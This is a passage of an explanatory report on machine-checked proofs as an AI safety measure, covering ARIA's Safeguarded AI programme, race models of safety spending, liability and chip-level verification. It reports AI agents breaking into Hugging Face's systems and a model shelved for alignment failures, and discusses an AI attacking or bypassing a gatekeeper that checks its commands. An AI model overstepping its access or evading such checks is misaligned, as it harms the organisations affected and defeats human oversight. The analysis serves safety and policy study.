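Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI can carry out a complicated harmful plan only if it can predict the world well. But a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker only has to predict the results of one. People also have to be able to trust the model behind a guarantee, whereas the attacker's model can stay inside a neural network that nobody can read.

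The two sides also disagreed about DNA synthesisers. Ammann suggested checking every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it could not infect people. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and she admits that nobody can do it yet. Omohundro proposed a simpler method, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and the machine would make nothing else. The 2023 paper had set a much stronger requirement, that designs be "provably safe for humans". A list makes the proof easy because people have already decided which sequences are safe. That supports Hatfield-Dodds's view of where the difficulty goes, although a synthesiser that nobody could trick into making unlisted sequences would still be very useful.

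Even a purely digital property can be impractical to specify or prove. One programmer who favours proof-carrying code thought it realistic to prove that a program has no buffer overflows. But he could not see how to state, let alone prove, that the program's ordinary-looking requests would never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database. The checker would need information about all the other software on the internet.

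Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open. She also doesn't think it suits problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Restricting the approach to these systems largely answers the complaint about feasibility, but it leaves out the AI systems most people now use.

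### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who planned to show that AI could do useful work behind a gatekeeper in areas such as energy and clinical trials, and so persuade people that powerful AI should only be used this way. By April 2025 nine teams were working on such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

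The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

A few months later the agency dropped a second round of physical applications as well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to AI advancing faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can download and run without it.

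In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The £18 million has gone to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

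The ARIA programme was set up to guard AI with proofs, but it now mostly uses AI to prove other software correct. This is partly a return to the lower layers. Ammann lists processors, firmware, compilers and operating-system kernels among the possible targets, and ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run the HACMS programme, which put seL4 on a helicopter. Some of the work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is testing products with industrial partners.

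Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration less than a year after the 2024 paper, which was rather early. Since then AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, as their work on 123 open-source libraries shows, so progress on the verifier has been more visible than progress on the other two components. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and several of the programme's projects are meant to help people inspect those specifications and assumptions.

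### How far the one-layer problem carries over

A proof about the AI's command protects the tank only to the extent that the layers enforcing it work correctly. As in the example with three layers, a perfect proof checker adds little safety if the other parts are likely to fail. The danger is greater than in ordinary software because the AI itself may be the attacker and could search every part for a flaw.

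The gatekeeper can be much easier to protect than the online shop, where an attacker can go straight to the application. If the gatekeeper runs on its own hardware and has only a narrow connection to the AI, then the AI's neural network, its servers and their operating system are all outside the trusted computing base. An attacker who controls all of them can still send only commands that the gatekeeper will check, much as the Red Team could destroy the helicopter's camera software without disturbing the flight. But if the checker is just another program on the AI's Linux server, an AI that takes over the kernel can send commands to the pump without any proof.

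The owner of one tank can install a separate gatekeeper without waiting for anyone else. Tegmark and Omohundro's larger aim, that powerful chips should run only programs that come with a proof, requires every maker of such chips to cooperate. Someone would also have to deal with the millions of chips already in use, which run any program their owners give them.

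## Whether AI developers would pay for proof

A developer that refused to release an AI model without a proof would wait for the proof while its rivals kept selling theirs. Suppose a new model will earn $1 billion a month for six months, until a rival's better model replaces it. If a proof costs $50 million and delays the release by two months, the developer also loses $2 billion in sales. If AI made the proof free but the delay stayed the same, the total cost would fall by only about 2%. The delay would cost much less if every rival had to wait too.

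A proof would also cost less if it didn't cover the model itself. The gatekeeper for the chemical tank checks each command separately, so the tank's owner could connect a newer AI model without proving anything about it. A proof about the model would have to be repaired or redone with each release.

Some developers also give a political reason for not waiting. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with democracies' need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, is not convinced by this argument.

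Knowing about a danger may not stop a developer either. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that a person's share of even an enormous risk can be small compared with what they gain by taking it. And if a rival would take the same risk anyway, holding back prevents little of the harm.

### A model of safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned this kind of race into a mathematical model. Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). The results are

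p = B·Xp^β and s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly more spending pays off. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

A developer's chance q of winning the race is its share of everybody's total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance σ that none happens is the product of all their separate chances. The winner gets a prize worth 1, and a disaster cancels the prize and costs each developer d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

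σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The formula shows why developers spend too little on safety. Raising σ by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (q + d) to the developer that pays for it. With two equal developers and d = 1, the increase is worth 0.015 to the one that pays and 0.03 to both together. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else.

The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. They found no formula for it, so they used a program that repeatedly computes each developer's best reply to the others' latest choices until the choices stop changing.

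When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each of two developers has 4 to 1 odds of not causing a disaster. The chance that neither causes one is 64%. Now suppose the price of computing rises and both developers halve their spending on performance and on safety. If θ is 2, each developer's odds improve to about 5.7 to 1 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 72%, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1 and the chance falls to 59%. In the full model, developers may also change how they divide their spending, but the threshold is the same.

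Nobody has measured θ for proofs. It is probably high for a proof that has to cover the AI system itself, since verification effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. It could be close to zero for a gatekeeper that checks only the AI's commands, although a more capable AI would search harder for a flaw in the gatekeeper. A tax on computing power might therefore help with proofs that cover the AI itself but discourage spending on proofs for a gatekeeper.

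Subsidising one developer's computing can raise or lower the chance of avoiding disaster. If the subsidy is large enough and d is above zero, that chance approaches 100%, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the developer that is more productive at improving performance is better, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it to compete. When θ is higher still, giving no subsidy worked best in the researchers' example. Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival may neglect safety to keep up.

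These subsidies lower the price of computing power, whatever the developer uses it for. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a discount for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. A checked proof could show that a developer had kept such a commitment, at least for properties that people can specify.

The model is useful mainly as a warning that well-meant policies can backfire. The researchers tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them. They also assumed that developers choose once, know each other's abilities, and gain nothing from a better or earlier system except a greater chance of winning. In a newer working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first, UChicago Harris (2026) reports.

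### Losses larger than the company

In the model, a disaster costs a developer d, and bankruptcy limits how large d can be. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who according to 80,000 Hours was the main staff writer of the American government's AI Action Plan, gave the example of a criminal using one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. The company would be insolvent long before it had paid for all the damage, so it has little reason to spend much money now on preventing such an attack.

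In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes this passage and replies that the incentive is too small but far from zero. He assumes that much of the company's value would vanish in a crisis, so the most it could lose is $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million.

Baker then assumes that each dollar spent on safety reduces risk by less than the one before. His results fit a rule in which every $20 million removes 90% of the remaining risk. The middle row of the table applies this rule to a company worth $2 trillion, the highest value that CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) gave for Anthropic before it listed its shares in November.

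| Who decides | Largest possible loss | Expected loss without spending | Best amount to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth $800 billion | $400 billion | $40 million | $13 million |
| Company worth $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million | $21 million |
| Society | $5 trillion | $500 million | $35 million |

Society has 12.5 times as much to lose as the smaller company but would spend only 2.6 times as much on safety. The $22 million difference still matters, because spending it would lower society's expected loss by about $100 million. The table also suggests that more valuable developers have more incentive to spend on safety, but Baker invented the rule behind these figures, and real safety spending may work less well than the rule assumes.

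Executives can lose money, and The National Memo's *The Big Whine* points out that they might also face criminal charges, which a company's bankruptcy would not cancel. But an essay in Noema observes that nobody could sue over human extinction. A developer can also profit from some of the danger it creates. CSIS's *Who Pays?* describes Anthropic as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main supplier of protection.

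Lawyers have suggested ways to make developers pay for more of the harm. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a proposal under which the other leading AI companies would pay whatever the responsible one could not. If five companies could each pay $400 billion, victims in Ball's example would recover 40% of their losses instead of 8%. Each company would then want evidence that the others were careful, and a proof would let it check their claims without having to trust them.

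Courts could also award punitive damages in smaller cases, based on the catastrophe that might have happened, so that a company pays while it still has money. LawAI concedes that estimating that risk is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but says any programme to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate.

### Parts that every developer needs

Much of what a proof needs, such as an accurate model of how a power grid behaves, would be useful to every developer. So each would be tempted to let the others pay for it, as the firms that relied on OpenSSL were.

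A few companies can reach an agreement much more easily than the thousand users of a free library. Competition law can make even a few companies nervous about meeting, but according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 allowed them to agree on safety standards. They could use the same meetings to share the cost of world models and proof tools. Small start-ups and developers in other countries would still benefit without paying, which might be acceptable if the companies that paid gained enough.

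Most of the benefit of less dangerous AI goes to people outside the industry. The economist Charles Jones calculated that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, or about $300 billion in the United States. DT Next's *Future-proofing* compares that with an estimate that the world spends a little over $100 million a year on the risk of extinction. Jones also found that heavy spending would be a mistake if the risk is low or nothing can reduce it. He didn't say how to divide the money, so his result does not show that proofs deserve a large share.

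### New infrastructure written in a hurry

AI developers may soon replace many of the lower layers for other reasons. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company where AI agents do most of the research. Human engineers usually work in separate software environments, so that one person's mistake doesn't break another's work. The separation wastes some computing power, and a company might give it up if AI agents could coordinate well enough without it. But it also protects the company from a hostile agent.

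New networking equipment needs new code too, some of it in places where a mistake could let an attacker in. If AI can make a kernel or job scheduler much faster, the company has a strong reason to let it try. Employees also often propose rewriting outside software for security, because an adversary may know of flaws in it. According to the essay, it is unclear how far this will go, but most gains in training speed will probably come from code that doesn't affect security.

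There are early signs of such replacements. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. He adds that Anthropic has stopped using Git, the free program most software companies use to track their code, and he hopes the company will replace Slack next.

New code tends to have more flaws than old code, as it did in Android. But a company that writes a scheduler for its own use doesn't have to support thousands of old programs, so it could choose a simple design that is easy to verify. The company would also benefit directly, because a break-in could let someone steal the model it has spent billions training. It therefore has more reason to pay for a proof than any user of OpenSSL had, provided it can keep working while it waits.

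### Why this market might do better

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and some own several layers. Google, for instance, designs AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so like Apple it can improve several at once.

Proof could also help buyers who can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A label is informative if the makers of bad products can't afford to copy it. If the checker works, a company can't produce a valid proof of a false statement however much it spends, and buyers can run the checker with little computing power.

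Suppose 500 banks would each pay an extra $1 million a year for an AI agent that provably can't send money to any account outside an approved list. A developer could then earn $500 million a year from a proof about the small program that approves payments. The developer couldn't sell a proof that the agent will never harm a customer, because nobody knows how to write a specification for that. Buyers are therefore more likely to pay for narrow guarantees, which would leave governments to deal with the largest dangers.

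Governments can also stop a product until they are satisfied, whatever the developer's rivals are doing. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, officials blamed a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. But the shutdown gave developers little reason to invest in proofs, because a company can't prepare evidence for a standard that nobody has published.

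*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more predictable arrangement. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A certifier could require a checked proof for any safeguard simple enough to have one. But the protection would also remove some of the incentive in Baker's table, so a lenient certifier could leave the public worse off.

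### Verification built into AI chips

A proof is of little use to the bank if the developer can secretly run a different program. An essay from the American think tank IFP proposes adding hardware to AI chips to solve this. A small "guarantee processor" would sit where data enters and leaves the chip, and sign statements about what the chip had done. A sealed enclosure would detect tampering, erase the secret keys and disable the chip.

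The hardware could confirm that a particular model had passed a safety test without revealing the model to the tester. It could also report how much computing power a training run used, or roughly where the chip was. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove some of these things with software alone, but according to the essay they are currently far too expensive for AI.

The essay compares AI today with the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't find out how far a car had been driven. The comparison is good, but an odometer reading doesn't tell the buyer whether the brakes work. A signed statement that a model passed a test is only as useful as the test. A statement that the chip is running a program with a checked proof would be more useful. Relying on either statement adds the guarantee processor, its firmware and its enclosure to the trusted computing base.

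IFP recommends a public programme of about $30 million over three years to build a working prototype, which industry would then develop further. It doubts that companies will do this alone, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. Cost can't be the main obstacle, since the sum is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A more likely obstacle is that few customers would pay for this hardware in their own chips, because it could also enforce a legal limit on how much computing power they use for training.

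Chip makers may see it differently if the hardware lets them sell to countries that export controls now exclude. Timing also matters because, according to the essay, the data centres built in the next few years will probably hold most future AI hardware. A design that arrives after they are built would miss many of the chips it was meant for.

### What developers did in 2026

The best evidence about whether developers are willing to delay comes from cases where they lost something by waiting. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. Just Security warned that this "only buys time", because other companies were likely to develop similar models.

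In February, Anthropic had already dropped a more general pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2023 model predicts this, since a developer can be careful only when its rivals are far behind.

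OpenAI did pause while its rivals kept working. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. In September the Associated Press reported a broader pause. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Mowshowitz calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended.

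These decisions are better evidence than a pledge because they delayed OpenAI's work. But they followed harm to other organisations or bad results in its own tests, when the company could expect lawsuits and angry customers. The delays were also short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, less than two months after the news that it had shelved version 6.1.

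In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly supported him. President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* suggests the companies may be acting out of self-interest, since a slower pace would suit firms that are struggling to finance and build data centres. Even if so, a joint delay might still make AI safer.

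None of this shows that developers will pay for proofs, because a company could use a pause for more testing or better monitoring instead. The proofs they paid for in 2026 are more direct evidence. Anthropic worked on proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind worked on proofs for Signal's encryption code. Both projects mostly covered other people's software, and neither delayed the release of an AI model. They show that developers will pay for proofs when doing so makes their models look good, but not that they will delay a release to get one.

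The White House accord is voluntary and mainly concerns outside inspection. It calls for evaluators who work inside the companies, though Mowshowitz described OpenAI's first attempt at this as only "somewhat embedded". Evaluators may find problems that lead to a delay, but the accord doesn't call for proofs.

State laws in California and New York rely on disclosure. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would turn their approach into federal law and permanently stop states from making their own rules. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents, but the bill would not require them to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. Under such rules, they would have no legal reason to pay for proof, the most expensive precaution.

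### Signs that the incentives had changed

A large customer could change developers' incentives with a single contract. If a bank or defence ministry refused to buy an AI agent without a machine-checked proof about its access controls, developers could compare the cost of the proof with a known amount of revenue. The contract would have to name the specification and let the buyer run the checker. Otherwise, developers could satisfy it by proving something trivial.

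An insurer could put a price on the same evidence. Suppose a developer pays $50 million a year for cover, and a proof that its agents can't leave their data centre would halve the expected claims. If the insurer cut the premium to $25 million, the developer would have a reason to spend up to $25 million a year on the proof. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the American government to make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI accidents, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Those estimates would be rough, but without them an insurer has no basis for a discount.

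A regulator would have the strongest effect on delay, because it could make every developer wait for the same proof. The regulator could start with a narrow requirement, such as a verified barrier between AI agents and the controls of the data centre they run in. The rule would be working if a company held back a finished model because the checker had rejected its proof, and the regulator held the company's rivals to the same requirement.
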